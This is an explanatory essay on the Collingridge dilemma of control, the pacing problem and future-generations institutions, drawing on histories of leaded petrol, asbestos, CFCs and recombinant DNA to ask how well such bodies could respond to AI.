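# The Collingridge dilemma and whether institutions for future generations can keep pace with AI

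## What are the dilemma of control, the pacing problem and a future-generations institution?

The Collingridge dilemma is a problem about when to regulate a new technology. Early on, a government could still change the technology's course cheaply, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say whether anything should change, or what. By the time the effects are clear, factories, habits and other technologies depend on it, so changing course is slow and expensive. David Collingridge (1945–2005), who worked in the Technology Policy Unit of the University of Aston in England, described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) and called it the dilemma of control. His research, from the late 1970s to the early 1990s, dealt largely with how people outside big organisations might gain some say over the technologies those organisations were promoting. Genus and Stirling (2018)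 complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that later writers constantly cite the dilemma but seldom engage with the arguments around it.

The dilemma now appears in much writing on AI, usually alongside the pacing problem, a different idea that is easily confused with it. Both are relevant to the few public bodies that represent people not yet born, most of them created to address slow environmental change.

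### The two halves of the dilemma

Half of the dilemma is an information problem. Collingridge claimed that in a technology's early years, people cannot know enough about its harms to warrant controlling it. A regulator may well have suspicions in the first year, but lacks a case strong enough to justify holding back something that many people want. Legislators who act without such a case can get the law badly wrong. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, cites the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984, under which, on a literal reading, people could be jailed for sharing a password with a spouse.

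More laboratory work would close at most part of the gap. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a young technology has no settled form, and that many of its effects appear only after firms have built it into products and sold them at scale, and people have changed their behaviour in response. For example, nobody could have learned how smartphones affect teenagers' social lives by examining a prototype.

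The other half of the dilemma is a power problem. In Collingridge's words, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". This happens because investment, habits and dependent systems grow around a technology, a process called entrenchment. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, compare an entrenched technology to a train on a track, because so many other technologies depend on it that it can hardly leave its path. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds a political reason. The benefits of an innovation tend to come immediately and go to identifiable people, while the harms tend to come late and spread thinly over everybody, so those who benefit have a reason to defend the technology before others know they have been harmed.

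The dilemma is hard to resolve because wide use both reveals a technology's effects and entrenches it. A government ordinarily cannot learn more about those effects without the technology becoming more entrenched.

Societies do control some technologies, so the dilemma is not an absolute law. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that decades of reasonably successful environmental and safety regulation refute the extreme version, but that the tension is real and widespread. Collingridge did not think the situation hopeless, as the position paper *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out, and he went on to propose ways of keeping technologies open to correction. Liebert and Schmidt observe that he is not very specific about what counts as "early" and "late", so anyone who applies the dilemma to a particular technology has to decide when those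 stages occur.

Let K be the moment when the evidence becomes strong enough to justify acting, and E the moment when acting becomes too costly. The window for action is the time between them, E − K. In the hard version of the dilemma, E comes before K, so there is no window. In a softer version, E comes after K, and a body that needs time R to respond can succeed only if R is shorter than E − K. In real cases these moments are less distinct, because the evidence and the cost of acting both increase gradually.

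### The pacing problem

The pacing problem is that a technology changes faster than the laws and institutions that govern it. Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, argued that the gap had grown because science and technology had sped up while legal and ethical oversight had slowed down. As a result, some technologies fall under rules that legislators wrote for earlier technologies, and others fall under no rules at all.

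The complaint is older than that book. Larry Downes had already stated as a law, in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009), that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. In *Recurring Dilemmas*, Bennett Moses (2007) found law described as losing a race with technology in writing about the Internet, computers, in vitro fertilisation and even railways, on which American lawyers had two treatises by 1858.

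Bennett Moses was wary of describing law and technology as runners in a race, because this implies that one could measure their positions. On her account, problems arise when an invention lets people do something they could not do before. Legislators may then need to pass a special law, or courts may not know how an existing rule applies. A rule may cover too much or too little, or the reason for it may have disappeared. An electric can opener raises none of these problems, however quickly it reaches the shops. Novelty therefore explains much of what people attribute to speed, and even a very quick legislature would have had to decide how to treat an embryo outside the body.

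Writers on AI often conflate the pacing problem with the Collingridge dilemma. *The Moral Check* (2026), for example, cites Collingridge's book as a source for the pacing problem and then treats regulators' lag as a case of the dilemma. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, arguing that policymakers face the dilemma and that slow legal institutions compound it. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) likewise lists scarce early information and continual change as separate features of emerging technologies.

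It is better to treat the pacing problem and the dilemma of control separately because they need different solutions. The pacing problem is that technology changes faster than institutions do, so it would disappear if institutions were fast enough. The dilemma of control is that a technology can become entrenched before its effects are understood, which can happen even when the technology itself hardly changes.

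Suppose water companies line two per cent of a country's pipes each year with a sealant whose recipe never changes. After thirty years in the ground, the sealant begins to shed a compound that damages the kidneys. There is no pacing problem, because the product stays the same and parliament can pass a law in a week. But for those thirty years, nobody has grounds for a ban. By the time doctors trace the first cases to the sealant, it lines sixty per cent of the pipes, the building code requires it, and the firms that made the old lining have closed. Parliament bans the sealant within a week, but digging up the pipes takes another generation.

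Now suppose a garden device drives off cats with a high-pitched tone, and its maker releases new software every fortnight that changes the tone. A vet can find out in an afternoon whether a given tone hurts cats, and an owner who dislikes the result can switch the device off without any loss to anyone. Collingridge's dilemma does not arise, because the effects are known early and the device stays easy to change. But the ministry in charge bans tones by frequency and takes two years to amend its list. The maker releases fifty-two versions in that time, so the list is always out of date. This problem would disappear if the ministry could amend the list in an afternoon.

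The ministry's only difficulty is R, the time it needs to respond. With the sealant, R is just a week, but responding that quickly doesn't help because E came before K. Speed helps against the dilemma only when K comes before E, leaving a window to act. A body that responds in months will then act in time more often than one that needs years.

### Institutions for people not yet born

A future-generations institution is a public body charged with representing, in present decisions, the interests of people not yet born. The argument for having one is that future generations are politically powerless, as the United Nations' *Intergenerational solidarity and the needs of future generations* (2013) puts it. They do not vote, and they depend on whatever concern the living have for them.

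Finland's parliament set up a Committee for the Future in 1993. Israel's parliament created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001, and Hungary's created a Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations in 2007. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner under a 2015 Act. *The Role and Activity of the Deputy Commissioner for Fundamental Rights* (Krajnyák, 2023) shows that their powers differ a good deal. The Welsh commissioner advises, does research and publishes reports. The Israeli commissioner could ask a parliamentary committee to wait while he gathered data on a bill, and in practice had something close to a veto. The Israeli parliament abolished the commission in 2007, after a single term. Krajnyák attributes this partly to its cost and partly to the fear that it had acquired too much authority. Hungary ended its commissioner's separate office in 2011 and moved the work to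 a deputy of the general human-rights ombudsman.

Most such bodies grew out of sustainable development. In 1987 the World Commission on Environment and Development, led by the Norwegian politician Gro Harlem Brundtland, defined this as development that meets present needs "without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their own needs". Because the definition includes future generations, an office that oversees sustainable development could look much the same as one that represents people not yet born.

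Hungary is a good example. *Novel institutions relating to sustainable development in Hungary* (Baranyai, 2008), a presentation from the commissioner's own office, reports that a "green ombudsman" was proposed during the preparation of the 1995 environmental protection Act but was dropped. A movement for new institutions to safeguard sustainable development followed. When parliament eventually created the post, the law tied it to the right to a healthy environment and required candidates to have a strong record in environmental law (Krajnyák), so expertise in computing alone would not have qualified a candidate.

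The United Nations took eight national bodies as models, but Krajnyák finds that very few of them present themselves as advocates for future generations. The rest defend the environment, sustainable development or, in Norway, children, except for Finland's committee, which serves parliament as a think tank on the future, science and technology.

Environmental harm often develops slowly, and for the question of timing, this matters more than the wording of any institution's mandate. The United Nations report considers consequences that appear after decades or even centuries, and climate impacts that may fall on people born five, ten or twenty generations from now. An office may lose little by spending two years studying such a harm. The same report recommends that living people give up some benefits where the risks to later people are "reasonably clear and consequential". Climate scientists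 can provide that clarity, but because of the information problem, the risks of a young technology don't become clear until late.

One response to that difficulty is anticipatory governance, which means building the capacity to steer a technology while it is still taking shape, by exploring several possible futures rather than predicting one. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which rates how well prepared countries are for the possibility of sentient AI, is based on this idea. It argues that waiting for proof would repeat the delay Collingridge described.

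Chesterman compares climate change with AI. Governments still find it hard to act on climate change, although it is a slow crisis with a fairly clear scientific consensus, whereas AI moves fast and there is no consensus on it. The book he was reviewing illustrates this pace, since it grew out of a doctoral thesis that Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, finished in 2021. Before publication in 2025, Maas expanded it to cover the mass adoption of AI after ChatGPT and then the excitement over AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. The effectiveness of a future-generations institution built for changes that take decades depends on whether it can respond within AI's window, if one opens at all, when the technology changes within months.

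## What did Collingridge propose to do about the dilemma?

Collingridge proposed to delay E, the moment when acting becomes too costly, by choosing technologies that people can still change cheaply once they have learned what is wrong with them. Most attempts to escape the dilemma of control instead try to predict a technology's effects better, so that K, the moment when the evidence justifies acting, comes earlier. Collingridge thought this hopeless for really new technologies.

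### Deciding under ignorance

Decision theorists distinguish risk from ignorance. Someone betting on a die decides under risk, because she can list the six outcomes, give each a probability and work out which bet pays best on average. Someone deciding under ignorance cannot list all the possible outcomes. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, repeats Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution cars would cause, let alone put a probability on it.

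Collingridge therefore rejected Bayesian decision theory, which tells people to assign probabilities to outcomes and pick the option with the highest expected value. He also rejected what he called justificationism, the belief that a decision is rational only if someone can fully justify it beforehand. He drew his alternative from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists can never prove a theory true but can discover that it is false, so science advances by exposing errors. Genus and Stirling explain that Collingridge applied this idea to technology. Since nobody can show in advance that a decision is right, people should prefer decisions whose mistakes they will notice and can correct.

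Collingridge calls such decisions corrigible. Suppose a council sends a new bus down the wrong street. Within a month, anyone who looks can see the mistake from the empty seats. The error cost, meaning what the mistake costs while it lasts, is some fuel and a driver's wages. The response time, from making the mistake to ending it, is a few weeks. The control cost, meaning the cost of the remedy, is a new timetable. If the council had laid tram tracks down the same street instead, the error cost, response time and control cost would all be much higher, though counting passengers would not cost much more.

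The bus decision is also insensitive to error, because choosing the wrong street costs little more than choosing the right one. Collingridge writes that such mistakes "make little difference to the final pay-off". The council therefore hardly needs to forecast passenger numbers, which is how his approach gets around the information problem.

A low control cost isn't enough if the damage continues after the remedy is applied. *Reversible Experiments*, which examines burying nuclear waste deep underground, considers separately whether an authority could switch to another method if problems arose and whether it could undo the harm already done. A factory's decision to release a chemical into a river is easy to reverse but not very corrigible if the factory can stop within a day and the chemical remains for a century.

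Collingridge advised making decisions that are easy to correct, choosing systems that are easy to control, and keeping future options open. He considered these three forms of advice equivalent. A system of many small units keeps more options open than one with a few large units, because its operators can replace part of it without giving up the rest.

Genus and Stirling nevertheless distinguish corrigibility from controllability. Corrigibility is how easily somebody can correct a particular error, while controllability is whether the wider society can redirect a technology, and how well, how quickly and at what cost. For example, a bus company might be able to move a stop overnight and still be free to ignore a town that wants fewer buses.

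### What flexibility costs

Flexibility usually costs money. In a passage that Croy quotes, Collingridge describes corrigibility as "paid for by high control costs", which is confusing because elsewhere control cost means the cost of the remedy. The passage makes sense if it refers to the price of building a flexible system. People pay that price at the start, whether or not anything goes wrong, and pay the control cost only if the decision was a mistake.

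In an invented example, a coastal council needs drinking water for thirty years and decides to desalinate seawater. It can build one large plant for £100 million, or rent forty small units for £130 million in all. Either way, the brine goes into the bay, and nobody knows whether it will kill the oysters. If it does, the loss will be £10 million a year, and a court will order the council to get its water elsewhere. Replacing the large plant would take six years and cost £80 million, while replacing the small units would take one year and cost only £10 million, because the council would stop paying rent on them.

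| | Large plant | Small units |
|---|---|---|
| Cost if the brine is harmless | £100m | £130m |
| Error cost if the oysters die | 6 × £10m = £60m | 1 × £10m = £10m |
| Control cost if the oysters die | £80m | £10m |
| Total if the oysters die | £240m | £150m |

Let p be the probability that the brine kills the oysters. In millions of pounds, the large plant then costs 100 + 140p on average and the small units cost 130 + 20p. These costs are equal when p = 30/120, or one in four. The council should pay for flexibility if it thinks the probability is higher than that. In general, the threshold is the extra price of the flexible option divided by the amount it cuts from later costs if the decision turns out to be wrong.

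If the council rents the units and the oysters thrive, its opponents can say it wasted £30 million, and nobody can show them the disaster it insured against. Officials who want to look competent have some reason to build the large plant even when p is well above a quarter.

### Why mistakes are hard to correct

Collingridge also asked what makes technologies inflexible in practice. One obstacle to flexibility is entrenchment, and another is competition between firms, countries or blocs of countries. Collingridge thought competition could reduce the range of approaches being tried. Once everyone assumes that a certain technology will dominate, rivals compete to improve it and stop exploring alternatives. They also become less willing to ask whether it was a good idea.

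He called a further obstacle the hedging circle, and his example was energy planning. Suppose a country has a peak electricity demand of 50 gigawatts and its power stations take ten years to build. The planners' best guess is that demand will reach 60 gigawatts in ten years. They think a blackout would be far worse than a few idle stations, so they hedge and build enough for 70. When the stations open, the electricity company has spare power and sells it cheaply at night, so households buy electric heaters and demand rises to 68 gigawatts.

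The planners now conclude that 70 was a good forecast and that 60 would have meant blackouts. They start their next forecast from 68 and add another margin. But the extra supply helped to create the demand, which might have stayed near 60 without it. Because the forecast looks accurate, nobody corrects the mistake. The method also makes insulation and small local generators look risky, because the planners judge every option by whether it could meet the inflated forecast. If stations took two years to build, the planners could wait to see how demand developed and would have much less reason to hedge.

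Expert dogmatism has a similar effect, because it keeps people from noticing errors. Collingridge thought that experts tended to be too optimistic and too technical, and to serve the large organisations and governments that commissioned their work. Genus and Stirling explain why ordinary procedures fail to expose this bias. Some groups can afford far more expertise than others, secrecy rules protect important facts from criticism, and a few people can dominate a field, as Kehoe did in the 1930s, when his findings led to a mistaken safety limit for lead. Collingridge saw nothing wrong with scientists acting as advocates, but he wanted institutions to expect experts to disagree, so that somebody has a reason to look for flaws in each expert's argument.

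The obstacle he studied in most detail was scale. He used four main indicators of an inflexible technology:

- a long lead time between the decision and the first use
- large units
- high capital intensity, meaning that most of the money goes into equipment before the technology produces anything
- dependence on special infrastructure that has no other use

Each of Collingridge's indicators of inflexibility makes mistakes harder to correct. With a long lead time, people learn about mistakes late, and with large units, they can't try the technology on a small part of the problem. When capital intensity is high, most of the money has been spent by the time anyone finds the mistake, and special infrastructure loses its value along with the technology it serves. Collingridge applied the indicators to nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle.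 Collingridge and Margetts later used the computerisation of the British social security system to argue that large government computing projects could also be inflexible, even though software looks easy to change.

The indicators are useful because officials can check them before a project starts, when nobody yet knows what harm it will do. For example, a ministry can find out in advance how long a power station takes to build. When even the control cost is unknown, Collingridge advised choosing the option with low fixed costs, so that a wrong decision loses less money.

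Size doesn't always make control harder, though. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that nuclear power, which Collingridge regarded as the clearest case of his dilemma, has been comparatively safe, partly because a small number of plants with competent operators are easier to monitor. This is a good argument about preventing accidents, but it doesn't show that a country could cheaply abandon nuclear power if it decided the whole programme was a mistake.

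### Small steps and many critics

Collingridge also drew heavily on Charles Lindblom, an American political scientist who described policy-making as "muddling through". Lindblom doubted that governments could plan comprehensively, because they have too little information and too little capacity to process it. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* traces Lindblom's influence on Collingridge and Edward Woodhouse, who applied trial-and-error learning to technology and blamed several expensive failures on a lack of such learning.

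Collingridge accepted both parts of Lindblom's incrementalism. The first is that governments should make small changes to what already exists, although many small changes can add up to a large one. The second is that the people a decision is likely to affect should take part in it, because their objections and adjustments help prevent the worst mistakes. Collingridge thought societies should avoid decisions they cannot take in small steps, and that debate about a technology should continue after its adoption, even if this sometimes means reversing a deep commitment. Genus and Stirling infer that he would have opposed subsidies and tax breaks that help a government's favourite technology crowd out the others.

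Collingridge went further in *The Management of Scale* (1992), arguing that trial-and-error learning requires different interest groups to share power, each with a veto. This is hard to reconcile with the need to respond quickly. A veto can stop a bad project before it begins, but once the project is running, the firm that profits from it can veto the remedy. Giving more people a say makes it more likely that somebody will notice and report a mistake, but it may also slow the response.

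Genus and Stirling also object that Collingridge does not explain how to decide who counts as affected, or how people with little power could gain real influence. They add that small steps may be too slow for a problem such as climate change, which calls for large changes soon. They argue that small steps can occasionally produce a transformation, but admit that the tension remains.

### Does flexibility need prediction after all?

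Croy agrees that corrigibility is valuable but thinks Collingridge gave a poor argument for it. If nobody can predict a technology's effects, nobody can estimate the error cost or know what to monitor. In 1908, people had neither the foresight nor the instruments to monitor the air for car exhaust. A developer cannot spend the whole budget on detecting and correcting errors, and Collingridge gives no way of deciding how much to spend.

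The council gets a threshold of one in four because it assumes that dead oysters would cost £10 million a year. At £4 million the threshold would rise to one in three, and at £50 million it would fall to about one in eleven. The council doesn't know the true cost or p.

Collingridge answered by comparing a decision-maker to somebody steering a system through surroundings she cannot predict. He argued that she can judge how flexible the system is by looking at the system alone. This is partly right. The council can learn from engineers and contracts that the large plant would take six years to replace and the small units one, without knowing anything about oysters. The control costs differ by £70 million, so if p is above 30/70, or about 43 per cent, the units are the better choice however little the oysters are worth. Below 43 per cent, the council can still use Collingridge's method to find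 the more flexible option, but it needs to know something about the bay to decide whether the flexibility is worth £30 million.

Croy has two further objections. First, mistakes may be inevitable, but they may also be rare or trivial, and it can be reasonable to accept less flexibility when time is short, as in the race to the moon or the search for a cure for AIDS. Second, "keep your options open" is poor advice if taken literally, because there are practically infinite options and every decision closes some and opens others. People want more good options, and they need some ability to predict to recognise them. The second objection seems weaker to the extent that one option, stopping, is useful against almost any harm, and Collingridge's indicators largely measure how expensive it would be to stop.

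Croy's own solution is to deny that people must choose between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. With most technologies, they are somewhere in between. The electric car was new in 1990, but people could foresee its effects much better than people in 1908 could foresee the car's. Where people know very little, Croy recommends developing a variety of options and making sure some are corrigible. As knowledge grows, the case for particular options becomes stronger and variety matters less.

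Collingridge may have been closer to this position than his talk of ignorance suggests. Genus and Stirling point out that he thought people could avoid big mistakes by learning from a class of similar decisions, even when they knew little about the technology itself. A planner who knows that large, slow, capital-intensive projects have often gone wrong has a rough estimate of p. This makes Collingridge's advice more practical, but it also means accepting Croy's main point, because a rough estimate of p is a prediction.

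### Purposes, users and values

In *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, Liebert and Schmidt question the dilemma itself. They find that Collingridge made three assumptions: that a technology has an early stage and a late one, that the knowledge people need is factual knowledge of consequences, and that control comes from outside, for example from politicians. They think these assumptions fit present-day research badly. Even basic research now usually has a practical purpose, which people can judge while the research agenda is still being set. For example, a funding panel can judge a proposal for a paint that hides number plates from speed cameras without waiting for evidence about its effects.

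Judging a technology's purpose early is easy, but it catches only harms that somebody intends or that follow fairly directly from the aim. In 1908, for example, nobody would have stopped the car because of its purpose. Liebert and Schmidt do not expect to eliminate the dilemma. They also worry that nobody would develop new technologies if governments took Collingridge's criteria seriously. That worry is reasonable if the criteria are absolute requirements, but less so if governments pursue flexibility only when its benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

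R. Johnston raised a different objection in *Social Studies of Science* in 1984, arguing that Collingridge treated technology as separate from society, which then tries to control it from outside. Collingridge replied the next year that the story of technology "obviously involves its social and institutional aspects as well". His case studies support him, since the competition and expert dogmatism they describe are social facts. But the preface to his 1980 book, quoted in *Speculating About Robot Moral Standing*, warns that by the time people discover the harm, a technology is often "part of the whole economic and social fabric". That wording suggests that technology starts outside the fabric and enters it later, which is roughly Johnston's complaint.

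The philosopher Asle Kiran developed the objection into an alternative. Kiran (2011), in *Responsible design*, argued that technology and society define each other, so designers cannot settle a device's social meaning before anyone uses it. Kiran (2012), in *Does responsible innovation presuppose design instrumentalism?*, applied this to a Dutch project in telecare, the remote care of patients using communication technology. Kiran advised the designers not to settle every ethical question through technical requirements, and to leave patients and staff room to shape how they used the equipment. This is mid-stream steering, which takes place between the early and late stages of the dilemma.

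Telecare shows why such steering might be necessary. Kiran, Oudshoorn and Verbeek (2015), in *Beyond checklists*, report that some doctors refused to use the equipment because it passed part of their responsibility to telecare centres, though they did not object to how it worked. But nurses who could not see their patients were less likely to judge them by age or ethnicity. People who used the equipment could notice both effects, which a designer would have had trouble predicting.

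Kiran's proposal is closer to Collingridge's than it first appears. Leaving room for users to change a device keeps its control cost low. It also shortens the response time, because the people who notice a problem can fix it. But this works only for problems that users can fix. A nurse can decide when to insist on a visit in person, for example, but she cannot reopen a hospital that closed because telecare was cheaper.

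A harder problem for Collingridge is that people must agree something is a mistake before they can correct it. *An absurdist ethics of AI* discusses an ethical version of the dilemma from Kudina and Verbeek, in which a technology may already have changed people's values by the time they know its effects. Kiran and colleagues mention the contraceptive pill, which separated sex from procreation and so contributed to a growing acceptance of same-sex relationships. A monitoring committee that was appointed before the pill and kept its original criteria might have recorded this change as damage. Collingridge hoped that experts who disagreed could appeal to shared "background values", but Genus and Stirling observe that people can dispute those values too.

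### The neglected half of the theory

Few writers who cite Collingridge discuss any of this. Genus and Stirling found that the more detailed accounts in the literature on responsible innovation (a framework for making research more responsive to society) mention corrigibility, but often reduce it to monitoring a technology and looking for errors. These accounts tend to leave out competition, expert dogmatism and the drawbacks of scale.

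Genus and Stirling think this omission matters politically. Researchers, funders and firms can agree to monitoring without giving anything up. Collingridge's other proposals would require governments to stop favouring particular technologies, expose the experts they commission to rival experts, and sometimes turn down the largest project even when its expected price is the lowest.

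## Does the history of earlier technologies support the dilemma?

The hard version of the dilemma of control implies that good evidence of harm always arrives after control has become too difficult. The histories of four technologies only partly support this. Credible warnings about leaded petrol and asbestos came while control was still fairly easy, but governments ignored them. The warning about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once used in refrigerators and spray cans, came after decades of use, yet governments phased them out fairly quickly. The biologists who first worked with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, paused their own experiments before anyone was harmed.

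| Technology | First credible warning | Effective control | Gap | Entrenchment by then | What made control possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol (US) | 1922 | 1976 (complete in 1995) | 54 years | Cars emitting 200,000 tonnes of lead a year | Catalytic converters, independent research |
| Asbestos (UK) | 1898 | 1999 | 101 years | Buildings, brakes and insulation across the country | Substitutes, pressure from press and unions |
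| CFCs | 1974 | 1987 (phase-out due by 1996) | 13 years | Refrigeration, air conditioning, foams, electronics | Few producers, substitutes they could sell |
| Recombinant DNA (US) | 1973 | 1974 | 1 year | A few laboratories | Small research community, public funding |

These dates involve some judgement. Britain first regulated asbestos dust in 1931, for example, and the United States banned CFCs as propellants in spray cans in 1978. Using those dates would shorten the gaps to 33 years for asbestos and 4 years for CFCs, but the gaps for lead and asbestos would still be far longer than the other two.

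### Warnings that governments ignored

In the early 1920s Thomas Midgley, chief chemist at General Motors, discovered that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped engines from knocking, which happens when fuel ignites too early. Needleman and Gee report in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service in 1922 that lead dust would hang over busy streets. Midgley replied that the average street would probably have no detectable lead, but admitted that nobody had done any experiments.

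In October 1924, lead poisoning killed five workers at one New Jersey plant and left 35 others with severe neurological symptoms. At a conference the Surgeon General called the following May, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson described the dilemma that Collingridge would set out 55 years later. He predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed.

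The Ethyl Corporation, which made the additive, suspended sales while a committee of scientists spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. The committee found no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that longer exposure might cause disease and urged the government to keep investigating. The government never did, and for the next forty years General Motors and Ethyl conducted and paid for all the research on the additive.

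Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist whose laboratory started with money from these companies and DuPont, dominated that research. He compared workers who handled the additive with others at the same plant, found lead in both groups, and concluded that lead in the body was natural and couldn't be very harmful. Critics pointed out that the second group had probably been breathing the fumes too. So Kehoe tested farmers in a remote village outside Mexico City, found lead in them as well, and drew the same conclusion. The geochemist Clair Patterson, who had learned to keep stray lead out of his samples while working out the age of the Earth, challenged this view in 1965. He and his colleagues showed that modern people carried some 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors, which meant that the lead levels in Kehoe's farmers were typical but the result of contamination.

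Collingridge treated early ignorance as part of any new technology. Much of the ignorance about leaded petrol was avoidable, because the committee had asked for long-term studies and nobody independent carried them out. Companies that stood to lose from the evidence controlled the research, so the power problem prolonged the information problem. As a result, K, the moment when the evidence justifies acting, came decades later than it had to.

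The delay was harmful because it let leaded petrol become entrenched. In 1921 Midgley drove to an engineers' meeting on petrol containing 30 per cent alcohol and praised the blend for running without knocking. By 1925, when his company had invested in lead, he was denying that any alternative existed. A decade later, at least 70 per cent of American petrol contained lead.

Control finally came when General Motors's interests changed. It sold Ethyl in 1962, and in 1970 it announced that it would fit its cars with catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases but are ruined by lead. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to reduce lead in 1973, and an appeal court upheld the order in 1976. The average American child's blood lead level fell by about 85 per cent between 1976 and 2000. Europe followed a similar path because Germany wanted converters to protect its forests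 from air pollution. If someone had invented a converter that tolerated lead, regulators might have taken much longer to act on the health evidence alone.

Asbestos has an even longer history of neglected warnings. Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos* begins with Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector who reported in 1898 that the dust was injuring workers' lungs. A French inspector counted about 50 deaths at a textile factory in 1906. By 1918, insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers, so people with their own money at stake already considered the evidence strong enough to act on. Britain regulated the dust in 1931, after a government study found lung scarring in 66 per cent of those who had worked with asbestos for at least twenty years. But the authorities brought only two prosecutions in the next 37 years.

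Part of the asbestos problem was real ignorance, though. Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, appears on average about forty years after a person first breathes asbestos dust, and doctors in South Africa established the link only around 1960. Gee and Greenberg argue that such delays help the industry. By the time workers exposed in 1930 fall ill, the factory is cleaner, so its owner can say that the danger is past, and nobody can prove him wrong for another twenty to forty years.

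The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) collected many histories of hazards, asking experts on each one to establish when the early warnings came and what people did with them. The report concluded that authorities had clearly ignored many early warnings and even some "loud and late" ones, though it accepted that nobody could have foreseen certain harms, such as the effect of CFCs on the ozone layer. This is good evidence that a lack of power was often a bigger obstacle than a lack of knowledge.

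The amount of proof a government demands also matters. Needleman and Gee describe how, in the 1980s, the British government asked a panel whether the evidence proved that lead was doing children "obvious harm". The American judges who upheld the EPA's order accepted that under a precautionary law, regulators should act before the harm occurs. A government that accepts reasonable grounds for concern can therefore bring K forward without new science, but it will act on more false alarms.

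### Late control that succeeded

CFCs are a better example of Collingridge's information problem. They were neither flammable nor very toxic, so a cautious official choosing a refrigerant in the 1930s would have had good reason to prefer them. In 1974, chemists first linked them to the loss of ozone, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. By then, whole industries depended on them.

According to the EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993), the United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, promising to halve CFC production by 1998. In 1990 the parties agreed to end production by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline to 1996. So countries were still able to restrict CFCs even though the technology was thoroughly entrenched.

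The damage is taking much longer to repair. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* projects that the ozone layer will recover to 1980 levels in 2040 over most of the world and in about 2066 over the Antarctic.

The most important substitutes were not yet on sale, so it is only roughly true that the treaty succeeded because substitutes existed, as people often say. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, reports that in 1988 observers did not expect commercial production of HFC-134a, a refrigerant without the chlorine that destroys ozone, before 1993. A year later DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, said it would start by the end of 1990. The company had a head start because it had spent some $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s. Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, notes that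 DuPont identified HFC-134a as a replacement in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980.

Governments had little idea beforehand how far they could cut CFC use. Early studies by the Rand Corporation and the US National Academy of Sciences put the largest possible American cut at 25 per cent and 50 per cent respectively. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, these studies drew on industry surveys and interviews, and supporters of deeper cuts lacked the technical knowledge to rebut them. An independent panel of technology experts under the ozone treaty later helped to overcome this problem. Estimates of the cost of controls can therefore be badly wrong when they come from the firms that would pay it.

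A substitute seems to do most to weaken entrenchment when the entrenched firms can profit from selling it themselves. Alcohol was available in 1921 but did nothing to stop leaded petrol. General Motors, DuPont and Standard Oil jointly owned the lead business and expected to earn much less from alcohol. HFC-134a helped to end the use of CFCs, although it wasn't yet on the market in 1987. When DuPont came out in favour of international limits on CFCs in 1986, many observers thought it was betting that it could dominate the market for their replacements.

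This also gave those firms a lot of influence over what replaced CFCs. Falkner describes how they favoured "drop-in" chemicals that resembled CFCs, and producers rushed to expand output of one called HCFC-22 although scientists were warning by 1988 that it might soon be unacceptable. HCFC-22 still damaged ozone, though less than CFCs did, and HFC-134a and related substitutes contribute to global warming, so the quickest way to replace CFCs caused some smaller harms of its own.

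### Early restraint by a small group

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to splice DNA from one species into another. Some feared that a modified microbe might escape and spread disease. Scientists at a conference raised the issue in 1973, and in July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg, a pioneer of the technique, publicly asked colleagues to postpone the most worrying experiments. Researchers observed the pause until February 1975, when about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the risk, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into rules for the researchers it funded.

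The scientists acted before K, when nobody had good evidence of harm. They could do so because they had hardly anything to dismantle. In *Social Control of Technological Risks* (UCLA Law Review), the environmental law professor Edward Parson also points to their source of funding and the small size of their field. Public agencies could attach conditions to grants, and the researchers were connected closely enough to discuss the danger in detail without much inflammatory rhetoric.

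The catastrophe that the Asilomar scientists feared never happened, but this doesn't prove that they assessed the risk well. Parson acknowledges that the scientists knew so little that their assessment may have been closer to a ritual, and that humanity may simply have been lucky. Asilomar is better evidence that a small group can pause research than that it can judge when to resume it.

### Parson's account of why some risks are easier

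Parson uses such cases to explain why the dilemma is severe for some technologies and mild for others. Societies need enough knowledge to choose a response and enough control to carry it out, and more of one can partly make up for a lack of the other.

Regulators understand a new technology's harms well when those harms are familiar. A factory may use a revolutionary process, but its smoke contains chemicals that regulators already know. In these cases, regulation usually lags at first and then catches up, because the argument for limits becomes easier to win as pollution grows.

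With nuclear power and civil aviation, knowledge is weaker, because a serious accident can develop in more ways than anyone can work out. But control is strong, because the few organisations that run the equipment can build in several layers of protection, and hardly anybody opposes strict safety in principle. In research such as the early DNA work, knowledge is even weaker and control is even stronger.

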